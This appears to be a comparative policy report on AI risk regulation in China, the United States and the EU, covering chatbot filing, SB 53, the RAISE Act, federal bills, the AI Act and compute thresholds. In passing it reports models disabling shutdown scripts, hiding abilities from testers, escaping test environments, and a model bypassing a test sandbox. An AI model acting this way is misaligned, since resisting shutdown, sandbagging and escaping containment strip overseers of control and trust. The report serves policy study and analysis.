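The company sends its assessment to the CAC's provincial office, along with the test questions, the list of blocked keywords, the user agreement and the rules for people who label its data. Officials test the model with their own questions before the file goes to the CAC in Beijing. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that one company failed its first attempt for reasons that were not very clear to its staff, and that the whole process took months.

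If the CAC is satisfied, it adds the chatbot to a public list and the company can launch. Officials call this "filing", but in practice it is a licence application, because the company must wait for approval. By the end of March 2025, 346 services had completed filing. A company that builds an app on another firm's filed model normally follows a simpler process, registering with the provincial office.

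After launch, the provider must label the chatbot's output and handle complaints. If the chatbot produces illegal content, the provider must stop it, retrain or otherwise correct the model, and report the matter to the authorities.

### What changed in 2026

Several rules from 2026 deal with what AI does to people or on their behalf, beyond the content it produces. *China's new AI rules*, published by IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, links this change to the growth of AI companions and agents, which can carry out tasks with little supervision.

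*China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026), an issue of the newsletter AI Safety in China by the Beijing organisation Concordia AI, describes the rules on AI companions that took effect on 15 July. The rules cover services that offer continuous emotional interaction and exclude tutoring bots and office assistants. Providers may not offer virtual partners or relatives to minors, and children under 14 need a parent's consent to use companion services. A draft would have required a human to take over a conversation when a user seemed suicidal. The final version calls for "necessary intervention measures" and contact with a guardian or emergency contact. This is easier for a company with millions of users, but it may leave a person in danger still talking to a chatbot.

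Ten government bodies also issued rules on AI ethics in April. Universities, research institutes and companies must set up committees to review AI projects before they start, and certain high-risk projects need a second review by experts. The draft had required a committee only "where conditions permit". These rules are a form of management-based regulation, though firms may pay an outside centre to do the review.

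In May the CAC and other agencies issued guidelines on AI agents. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), developers must improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a security risk alongside more familiar risks such as poisoned data.

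China's Supreme People's Court issued a 24-article opinion on AI disputes in September, covering fault, platform liability and evidence, according to MLex's *China top court issues first AI dispute guidelines, leaves copyright questions open* (2026).

Whether China will pass a general AI law remains uncertain. In April, legal scholars at Nanjing University proposed a 13-page "basic law" that lists banned uses and high-risk activities. It was the third such proposal from Chinese academics. Two articles in state media the same month argued against comprehensive legislation, one because conditions were "not ripe". But in August, a senior Foreign Ministry official told a UN meeting that China was speeding up its research into broader AI legislation.

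### The AI Safety Governance Framework

China addresses the risks of advanced models most clearly in guidance that companies have no legal duty to follow. Under the CAC's direction, TC260 has published a new version of its AI Safety Governance Framework each September since 2024. The first version listed risks and countermeasures. DLA Piper's *China releases AI safety governance framework* (2024) points out that, unlike the AI Act, this version did not attach particular duties to different levels of risk.

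Version 2.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, released in September 2025, divides risks into three groups. Inherent risks come from the technology itself, such as a model producing false information. Application risks come from its use, such as fraud with a cloned voice. Derivative risks are wider effects on society, including lost jobs and, at the extreme, the loss of human control over AI.

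It also introduced a system for grading risk at five levels, according to what an AI system is used for, how intelligent it is and how widely people use it, as reported in *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* by SESEC, a European office that follows Chinese standards. A capable chatbot with 100 million users would therefore rank above a simple program used in one workshop. These factors are rough substitutes for probability and severity, so nobody has to estimate either directly. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, a 2025 Carnegie Endowment paper by Sheehan and Singer, calls the grading system "relatively high-level and a bit bureaucratic", though ten days after publishing the framework, TC260 began recruiting organisations to draft a formal grading standard.

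Version 2.0 gives more attention to catastrophic misuse than the first version did. It warns that extremists could use AI to learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and recommends that developers keep sensitive material on these subjects out of training data. It also warns that criminals could build malicious models from open-weight ones, which anyone can download and modify. Sheehan and Singer find the response to that danger unsatisfying because it only calls for better assessment of how security flaws spread. The gap is serious because Chinese companies release many of the world's best open-weight models.

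The treatment of loss of control has become more concrete with each version. The 2024 version said that nobody could rule out a future AI that acquired resources, copied itself and sought power. The 2025 version added that this might follow a sudden leap in intelligence, and recommended "circuit breakers" and one-click controls for extreme situations. Version 3.0, from 2026, describes reports that some models disabled shutdown scripts, some hid their abilities from testers, and some broke out of test environments and into real systems to improve their scores. It also separates agents and robots from other applications, and has an appendix on managing the risks of agents.

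The framework has no legal force, but it can still influence how China regulates companies. In a television interview carried by 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the law scholar Wen Yuheng described version 3.0 as guidance that regulators can use as a yardstick when they supervise companies. Sheehan and Singer compare version 2.0 with NIST's voluntary framework in the United States, but expect China to turn its guidance into binding standards much faster. Four months after the first version came out, TC260 published a draft plan of the standards needed to implement it, and some of those standards, on labelling, were in force by the following autumn.

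### Frontier-risk proposals from Chinese institutions

The most detailed Chinese method for managing frontier risks is the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, which Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, published with Concordia AI in July 2025. The framework comes from outside the regulator, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) lists it among the independent proposals in a field whose main standards predate frontier models.

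The two organisations use two thresholds. A yellow line is an early warning, for example that a model can now help someone make a biological weapon. A red line marks a risk they consider intolerable. Evaluators judge where a model stands by considering the setting in which people will use it, the source of the threat and the abilities that would make the harm possible. Developers may deploy a model below the yellow line with routine monitoring. Between the lines, they should add safeguards and restrict access. Above the red line, they should suspend deployment, development or both.

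Shanghai AI Laboratory tested leading models against these thresholds in 2025 and found none above a red line. Most were in the yellow zone for persuasion, and the researchers could not rule out that most were also in the yellow zone for biology and chemistry. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*, by August 2026 risk indices on the organisation's monitoring platform had risen severalfold and multiple models had crossed a key threshold.

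Bird & Bird's *China TMT Bi-monthly Update July and August 2025 Issue* (2025) reports that 18 companies had disclosed what they had done under a set of voluntary AI safety commitments. Such commitments give outsiders something to check, but a developer that crosses a red line in the Shanghai framework breaks no law by continuing.

### Risk regulation or content control?

Some specialists see the Chinese approach mainly as political control. Currie, Schlagwein and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking technology regulation in the age of AI risks*, write that it aligns AI with state ideology and puts control ahead of transparency. Sheehan and Singer agree that the main motive for the binding rules has been to control politically sensitive content, with privacy, discrimination and jobs as secondary concerns. But they also take the newer guidance seriously as evidence of how Chinese experts think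 about catastrophic risks. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* suggests that the yearly updates have a bureaucratic motive, to help the CAC keep its influence over AI policy.

China's rules tie strictness to assessed risk about as well as the AI Act does, since both rely on categories that officials chose in advance. A government can regulate by risk and still count dissent as a harm. The stronger objection is that people outside the party-state can do little to dispute what counts as harm or to find out how officials tested a particular chatbot. "Content control" is a more informative description of the chatbot rules than "risk regulation", but it fits the rules on companions and agents much less well.

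Enforcement still concentrates on content. People's Daily Online's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reports that a national campaign had removed more than 5.61 million items and acted against over 49,000 accounts and 2,400 websites and apps by early September. The campaign targeted false information, violent or vulgar material, impersonation and content that infringes on minors' rights. Many of these are harms that any government might pursue, but none concerns weapons or loss of control, and neither appears among the 31 risks in the 2024 test document.

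Political leaders do talk about loss of control. President Xi Jinping said in July 2026 that AI should "always remain under human control". In August a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, bypassed a test sandbox at Britain's AI Security Institute. China's methods of checking for such behaviour are less developed. In CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's technical centre, said that China urgently needed regular professional testing of safety guardrails, contaminated training data and backdoors in open-source components. Chinese standards allow developers to commission outside safety assessments, and the guidance encourages them, but officials have not yet added a frontier-risk test to the approval that every public chatbot needs.

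## How the United States uses voluntary risk management and catastrophic-risk laws

The United States has no federal statute on the safety of frontier models. NIST's voluntary framework covers almost any risk from AI. California and New York have passed binding laws, but the laws apply to only a few companies and cover only catastrophic risks. California's has been in force since January 2026, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027.

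### NIST's four functions

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) divides the work of managing AI risks into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. For example, a company that sells software for ranking job applicants might use these functions to manage the software's risks.

Governing covers the whole organisation. The company decides who is responsible for risk, who can stop a release and how much risk it will accept. Mapping means working out a particular product's context, including who will use it, whom it will affect and what could go wrong. Those affected include rejected applicants, who may never see the software. To measure the risks, the company chooses tests, such as comparing how often equally experienced men and women reach the top ten. To manage them, it decides which problems are most urgent and acts on those first.

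NIST's framework is close to the ISO 31000 loop, but it makes governance a separate function that runs through the others. Under the framework, a trustworthy system should be reliable, safe, secure, accountable, explainable, protective of privacy and fair.

The framework leaves the level of tolerable risk to each organisation and to any laws or industry norms that apply to it. NIST wrote it for organisations of every size, in every sector and for any use of AI, so no single limit would make sense. An error rate that is harmless in software recommending films could be fatal in a hospital. The framework advises organisations to stop development and deployment when a risk is unacceptable, but they judge when that is. Two companies could find the same gap between men's and women's rankings and both follow the framework, even if one withdrew its software and the other kept selling it.

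NIST is now revising version 1.0 of its AI Risk Management Framework. In July 2025 the White House told the agency to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. Because the framework is only guidance, the White House can change which harms it covers without a vote in Congress. According to its web page on the framework, NIST also published a supplement on generative AI in 2024 and a concept note for one on critical infrastructure in April 2026.

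### What California counts as a catastrophe

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, California's frontier AI law, in September 2025, a year after he vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists the requirements legislators dropped from SB 1047, including yearly outside audits, the ability to shut a model down completely, and safety measures before training began.

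SB 53 deals with catastrophic risk. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets four conditions, all of which must hold:

1. The risk is "foreseeable and material".
2. By developing, storing, using or deploying a frontier model, the developer would contribute materially to the harm.
3. A single incident would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage or loss.
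4. In that incident, the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; or it evades the control of its developer or user; or, without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

The definition excludes risks from information available elsewhere in much the same form, from lawful activity by the federal government, and from harm involving other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. Falling share prices do not count as property loss, so investors' losses on their shares in a stock market crash caused by a model would not count toward the $1 billion condition.

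A model counts as a frontier model if its developer used more than 10^26 operations to train it, including any later fine-tuning. This compute threshold, above which stricter rules apply, is only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is. Anyone who trains such a model is a frontier developer, but most of the duties fall on large frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

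### What developers must publish and report

A large developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". The framework must explain how the company decides whether a model's capabilities are dangerous, what it does about those that are, and how it uses outside assessors. It must also cover the security of unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that let anyone who copies them run the model. The company must review the framework every year and, within 30 days of making a material change, publish the new version and justify the change.

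Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model, stating the model's intended uses and any restrictions. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments. They may redact trade secrets and information whose disclosure would endanger security.

Large developers must also assess the risks of using their models internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. They send summaries of these assessments to California's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. This matters because a company may use a powerful model for its own research long before it sells access.

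All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. Incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk and loss of control that kills or injures someone. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke deception and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Theft of a model's weights counts only if it results in death or injury, so SB 53 would not require a developer to report the theft of a model capable of helping to make weapons until someone was hurt.

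SB 53 is a form of management-based regulation. It requires large developers to publish and follow their own frameworks for managing catastrophic risk, which the legislature found major developers were already doing voluntarily but inconsistently. The law does not set an acceptable level of catastrophic risk or forbid the release of a dangerous model, and a developer may write a weak framework as long as it follows it. Publication lets outsiders compare companies' promises, and the law protects employees who work on these risks if they report serious dangers or violations.

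The penalties are small for companies of this size. Only the attorney general can sue, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. The most serious breaches of the EU's high-risk rules can cost a large company 3% of its turnover.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York legislators passed a tougher bill in June 2025. It would have banned the release of any frontier model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The ban would have set a risk acceptance criterion, though a vague one.

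Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after legislators agreed to change it. According to *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), by the law firm DWT, Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amendments, which she signed on 27 March 2026, replaced the original text with one much closer to California's and removed the ban.

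The definition of catastrophic risk in the New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026) matches SB 53's, as do the compute and revenue thresholds. The main differences are in supervision:

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe one has occurred |
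| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Schedule for internal-use summaries | Every three months, unless the developer chooses another reasonable schedule | Every three months, unless the office agrees to another |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | No |

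Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state until it has filed a statement with a state office naming its owners and contacts. This requirement resembles a licence, except that the office does not have to judge whether the model is safe. Large developers also pay the office's costs. The law firm Davis Polk (2026) notes that the responsible department can make rules to implement the Act, so the duties may become more specific without another legislative vote.

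### Hard cases for the definition

If terrorists use a chatbot's advice to make a nerve agent and kill or seriously injure exactly 50 people with it, the attack falls one casualty short of the threshold in the two laws. An attack that injures 45 people and causes $900 million in damage also falls short, because the laws do not add injuries and property damage together.

The cut-off matters more when a developer is deciding whether to report an attack than when it is planning safeguards. Nobody can tell in advance whether a nerve agent would injure 50 people or 500, so a sensible developer will treat any such attack as potentially catastrophic when planning. But if an attack killed 40 people, the developer's lawyers could argue that the catastrophic risk had never materialised, and the state could reply that it had, on a smaller scale than the developer feared.

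The words "single incident" are harder to apply. Suppose a flaw in a model leads AI agents, acting without supervision, to steal $10,000 from each of 200,000 bank customers. The total is $2 billion, and theft is on the list of conduct, but neither law defines "incident". The loss is twice the required $1 billion if the whole series of thefts counts as one incident, but far below it if each theft counts separately. Until a court or regulator settles the question, developers have a reason to prefer the second reading.

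Slow damage is even less likely to qualify. A popular chatbot might give slightly wrong advice about combining medicines, and 300 people might die over four years. These deaths did not come from a single incident, and they would not qualify even without that requirement, because the chatbot has not assisted with a weapon, acted like a criminal or escaped anyone's control. The list of conduct therefore excludes many harms that would meet the casualty threshold. It also excludes gradual job losses, which Chinese guidance treats as a risk of AI.

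Legislators deliberately made the definition narrow to address extreme risks without burdening smaller companies, and both laws leave other legal duties in place. The families of the 300 patients could still sue, although they might struggle to prove that the chatbot caused the deaths. This defence of the narrow definition is less convincing for the bank thefts, which would do catastrophic damage by the legislators' own measure.

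California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to SB 53's definitions of frontier models and developers each year, starting by January 2027. This duty does not cover the definition of catastrophic risk. New York's office can recommend changes to any part of the RAISE Act in its annual reports, which begin in 2028.

### The fight over a federal law

Federal politicians have tried several times to limit state AI laws. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. In December, President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to challenge state laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", as DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports. An executive order cannot repeal state laws, but Congress can override them, which is called preemption.

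In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026), the draft would have preempted for three years state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, while leaving states free to regulate their use. Large developers would have had federal duties similar to those in SB 53, and licensed outside organisations would have checked their work every six months. The draft also omitted "single incident" from the definition of catastrophic risk, which would have made it easier to count the bank thefts as one.

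Some safety groups opposed the bargain. In Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, argued that it would turn the minimum protection that state laws provide into a maximum. The sponsors replied that a national standard would work better and that state attorneys general could still enforce it.

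In July Obernolte and Trahan introduced a separate bill on frontier models, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It restores the words "single incident" but goes further than the state laws by defining an acceptable level of risk mitigation. A developer's safeguards must be good enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. A very useful model could therefore pass despite a considerable chance of disaster, and someone would have to weigh, for example, faster drug discovery against the possibility of a pandemic.

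Under the bill, licensed outside verifiers would apply this test, but only to developers that had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Provisional orders would last up to 45 days and final ones up to 90, and the Secretary could renew them only after a new finding of danger. The bill would also stop states from imposing new duties on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, audits or incident reports. The summary lists SB 53 and the RAISE Act among the bill's targets.

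House committees approved 11 AI bills in summer 2026, but none had reached a vote of the full House as of 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a different plan, according to a Reuters report summarised in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Their draft would give developers a duty of care, requiring them to design products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge its decisions in court. The draft would also override state AI laws. The negotiators had not published a text by mid-September.

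Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes two further plans that Democrats had put forward by early October. A House Democrat drafted a bill to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, and the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee released a framework for dealing with catastrophic risks.

Congress had enacted none of these proposals by early December 2026. The administration prefers voluntary measures, and in June Trump signed an order setting up a system for developers to share frontier models with the government for security testing before release. His December 2025 order likewise favoured a national standard that would burden companies as little as possible. Without Trump's support, a bill giving the government power to block models would probably need a two-thirds vote in both houses to overcome a veto.

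### One chatbot under three sets of rules

Suppose an American company with $2 billion in annual revenue offers a chatbot to the public in the EU, China, California and New York. The chatbot runs on the company's own frontier model, and the company advertises it as useful for almost anything.

In China, the company must test the chatbot's answers and wait for the internet regulator's approval before launch. In California, it can publish its transparency report and launch the same day. From January, it will be able to do much the same in New York once it has filed its disclosure statement. In the EU, the company has duties as the provider of the model, which the next section covers. Under the Commission's draft interpretation, it will also become the provider of a high-risk system when the high-risk rules start to apply in December 2027, because its advertising does not exclude uses such as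 recruitment.

The three systems treat the same behaviour by the chatbot very differently:

| What the chatbot does | EU | China | California and New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks women below equally qualified men | A risk to fundamental rights. From December 2027, the company must reduce it and employers must oversee the chatbot's use. | Discrimination, which the company must test for and prevent. | Outside the frontier laws. Employers may still be breaking discrimination law. |
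| Calls for an end to one-party rule | Not a risk under the AI Act. | Probably illegal content, which the company must stop and report. | Outside the frontier laws. |
| Helps a user make a nerve agent | A systemic risk, which the company must assess and reduce. | A danger that official guidance describes, but not one of the 31 risks in the 2024 test document. | A catastrophic risk if more than 50 people could be killed or seriously hurt. The company must follow its own framework. |

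The nerve agent is the most dangerous of these cases, and China, California and New York all lack an official check designed to catch it before launch. California and New York name the danger in their laws, but those laws don't give officials the power to refuse approval.

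## Systemic risk and the EU's rules for general-purpose models

The AI Act sets the duties for most AI systems according to their intended purpose, but a general-purpose model has no single purpose, so officials cannot judge how dangerous it is on that basis. The same model might rank job applicants, correct a student's essay and explain how nerve agents work.

The Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems solve part of this problem by making a chatbot's maker responsible for every high-risk use that it doesn't exclude. This covers recruitment but not making a nerve agent, because the high-risk uses listed in Annex III are ones that organisations openly buy software for.

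The Commission's 2021 proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models. *Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025) recounts how ChatGPT came out almost two years later, in the middle of the negotiations, and nearly derailed them. Legislators responded by adding a separate chapter for these models. As the European Parliament's research service puts it, the Act therefore regulates systems by risk and models by capability.

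### Three meanings of "systemic risk"

The strictest rules in the new chapter apply to models with systemic risk. The text in the European Commission's *Article 3* defines this as a risk that meets three conditions:

1. It is specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models.
2. It has a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
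3. It can spread at scale along the value chain, which includes the companies that build products on a model and the customers who use them.

For example, a model might tend to write code with a particular security flaw. If 5,000 software companies use the model, the flaw could end up in 5,000 products before anyone notices.

This example is close to what systemic risk means in finance. Carey quotes an EU definition of it as a risk of disruption in the financial system that could seriously damage the internal market and the real economy. Typically, one bank fails and cannot repay others, which then fail too, so the danger comes from the connections between institutions. By contrast, one person with a capable chatbot might carry out a nerve-agent attack without any failure spreading between companies.

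Carey argues that the AI Act stretched the concept of systemic risk by including harms that arise when models interact with society. Financial crises are also well documented, whereas Carey calls the systemic risks of general-purpose models speculative. That contrast has weakened. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with advisers nominated by more than 30 countries, found growing evidence that criminals and state-linked groups are using AI in real cyberattacks.

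Confusingly, Bengio and colleagues use "systemic risk" for something else. They divide the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and the last category covers effects on the labour market and on people's autonomy. The same event can therefore be systemic under one definition and not under another:

| Who uses the term | A chatbot helps with a nerve-agent attack | AI causes widespread job losses |
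|---|---|---|
| Financial regulators | Not systemic, unless it disrupts the financial system | Not systemic, unless it disrupts the financial system |
| The AI Act | Systemic | Arguably systemic, as a harm to society as a whole |
| Bengio and colleagues | Malicious use | Systemic |

### Which models the rules cover

The Act measures a model's size by the computation used to train it, counted in floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic, such as one multiplication). According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model generally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. Every provider of such a model has some basic duties, including having a copyright policy.

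Under the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model has systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities. The law presumes a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a hundred times the threshold discussed above. A model below 10^25 can still qualify if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models, but the Act sets no test score for deciding this.

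The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative, or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists, if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent. The criteria, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models*, include the number of parameters (the learned numbers inside the model), the training data, the computation and the model's reach. One marker of reach is having 10,000 registered business users in the EU. Carey objects that the Act doesn't explain how to weigh these criteria against each other, or whether a model has to meet all of them.

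A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider can then try to rebut the presumption, but it has to argue from the model's capabilities (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). The Commission must also publish a list of models with systemic risk (Taylor Wessing, *Obligations on GPAI providers*).

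The EU's rules sort general-purpose models into just two categories, those with systemic risk and those without. *Article 55*, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's unofficial copy of the law, sets out four further duties for providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it do harm. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, and protect the model and the computers it runs on against attack.

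These duties also apply to free, open-source models with systemic risk. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

### From framework to model report

Article 55 doesn't specify how much testing is enough or which risks to test for. Much of that detail is in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a voluntary code developed in consultation with more than a thousand interested parties, including the companies it was meant for. It has three chapters, and the longest, on safety and security, applies only to providers of models with systemic risk.

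An American company that wants to offer its frontier model in the EU as a general chatbot would start by writing a Safety and Security Framework, which describes how the company will keep systemic risks at an acceptable level. The company must put the framework into practice, keep it up to date and notify the AI Office of it.

The company then has to identify the risks. The Code specifies four that every signatory must assess, which METR, an organisation that tests AI models, lists in its sample *Safety and Security Framework*:

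- cyber offence, such as helping someone break into a hospital's network;
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk, which includes the nerve agent;
- loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or stop the model;
- harmful manipulation, such as changing people's beliefs or behaviour on a large scale by deceiving them.

The *International AI Safety Report* covers similar dangers under malicious use or malfunctions, and none of them under systemic risks.

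Signatories must also look for other risks that fit the legal definition, but they have more freedom to choose which ones to pursue. Carey criticised a draft of the Code for moving risks to fundamental rights from the compulsory list to one for "potential consideration". Carey argues that this happened because developers supply most of the expertise, so the process favours risks that engineers can measure.

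For each risk, the company tests the model, estimates how harm might occur and decides whether the risk is acceptable under criteria it has largely set itself. It often has to use methods that are at least state of the art, unless a simpler method can conclusively rule out the risk. It also has to consider how people will use the model, including the software they might connect it to. For example, a model that cannot plan a cyberattack alone might be able to do so with a web browser and a tool for running code.

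If the nerve-agent risk is too high, the company could filter dangerous chemistry out of the training data, train the model to refuse certain requests, or release it first to a small group of users. BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* gives similar examples of safeguards.

Before releasing a model, the company sends the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report on the risks it found, its analysis of them and the safeguards it chose. According to Kennedys' *Transparency, copyright, security*, the company has to show why the remaining risk is acceptable. California requires less, since a developer there can publish summaries of its assessments without justifying the level of risk. But the company can launch the model without the AI Office approving the report, so the Code doesn't create a licence like China's.

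After release, the company keeps monitoring the model and reports serious incidents. If the model contributes to a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, such as a power grid, the first report is due within two days. The usual deadlines in California and New York are longer.

The Code also covers the company's internal organisation. Companies need to assign four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the arrangement works. An engineer who wants to ship the model should not also certify that it is safe. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examines how these arrangements reflect good practice in other safety-critical industries.

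### What signing the Code does for a company

Under Article 55(2), providers "may rely on" the Code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard exists. Only a harmonised standard creates a presumption of conformity, meaning that regulators will assume that a company following the standard complies with the Act. Some accounts, including one by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, overstate the Code's legal protection by saying that it also creates this presumption.

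If a company had followed a harmonised standard, the Commission would have to rebut the presumption that it complied before fining it for inadequate testing. A company that has followed the Code can offer this as evidence, but it gets no such presumption. No provider can get the presumption yet. The European Parliament's research service found that by October 2026 the Commission had not even requested standards for general-purpose models.

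Signing the Code still has advantages. A company that doesn't sign must find other adequate means of compliance and persuade the Commission that they work, without knowing in advance what the Commission will accept. The Commission must also take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine. These advantages probably outweigh the added paperwork for a company that would have tested its model thoroughly anyway.

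### How well computation predicts danger

The number 10^25 determines which companies have to do most of this work. Erben, Negele and colleagues explain how to calculate a model's total in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2025), an outside study for the Commission's research centre. The simplest method uses the formula

C = 6 × N × D

where C is the training computation, N is the number of parameters that the model uses at each step and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. Producing a prediction takes about two operations per parameter for each token. Working out how to correct the parameters afterwards takes about four more, which gives the six.

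Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying these two numbers together and then by six gives an estimate of 3.8 × 10^25 operations, nearly four times the threshold. A more detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25, so the simpler estimate is only about 6% too low.

Officials can check such figures from the hardware. If a company runs 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, at 40% of that speed, it will reach 10^25 operations in about 29 days. Erben and colleagues found that the two methods' results differ by at most a factor of two.

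According to a recital on artificialintelligenceact.eu, legislators wanted thresholds to be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, capabilities and systemic risk. A computation threshold can do this only if computation predicts capability and capability predicts risk, which is harder to establish than how much computation a model used.

The evidence supports the first link on average. Among 231 language models that Erben and colleagues cite, those trained with more computation were clearly better at predicting text, and computation also helps predict average scores across many tasks. But it does not reliably predict performance on any single task. This is a serious weakness for risk assessment, because whether a model can help make a nerve agent depends on a few particular skills.

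The second link is weaker. Erben and colleagues, who support compute thresholds, write that the relationship between capabilities and systemic risk "remains poorly understood".

Developers also have more and more ways to improve a model without a huge training run. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) describe four that can slip past a compute threshold:

- fine-tuning, or giving an existing model some extra training;
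- reusing one model to teach another, as in distillation, where a smaller model learns from a larger one's outputs;
- expanding a small trained model into a larger one, so that training doesn't start from nothing;
- using more computation at inference, when the finished model is answering a question.

These techniques are now central to AI development. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from work done after the initial training, although larger training runs still help. CERRE, a Brussels think tank, warns in *AI Act and Tech Neutrality* (2025) that this shift may quickly make computation a poor proxy for risk.

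Erben and colleagues reply that extra computation at inference happens downstream, outside the control of the developers the thresholds target. This argument holds for a model that other companies download and run, but it is less convincing for a chatbot like OpenAI's, where the company that trained the model also runs it and decides how long it may work on each answer.

### A cheaper copy of an older model

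Suppose a small company wants a model as good as Llama 3.1 405B. The company pays for Llama to write 1 trillion tokens of worked answers and adds 11 trillion tokens of other text. It then trains a model with 50 billion parameters on all 12 trillion tokens. Thanks to better methods and data, the new model matches Llama on every test, including the chemistry ones.

Training the new model takes 6 × 50 billion × 12 trillion operations by the formula, or 3.6 × 10^24. Llama uses another 0.8 × 10^24 to write the worked answers, at two operations per parameter for each token. The total of 4.4 × 10^24 is less than half the threshold, so the law does not presume that the new model has high-impact capabilities, even though it matches Llama, which the law does presume to have them.

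The result would change if the company also had to count the computation used to train Llama, which would bring the total to about 4.2 × 10^25. But that rule would be hard to apply more widely, because developers often train on the output of closed models that they can reach only over the internet, and they cannot know how much computation went into those models. Erben and colleagues would leave general-purpose synthetic data out of the count altogether, partly because a developer may generate a hundred answers and keep one.

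The Commission has the power to designate models, but it would struggle to show that a new model equal to Llama 3.1 is equivalent to the most advanced models, unless the new model has a very wide reach. High-impact capabilities are defined as those that match the most advanced models, and Llama 3.1, which came out in 2024, is far behind the most advanced models of December 2026. Meta could use the same argument to rebut the presumption about Llama.

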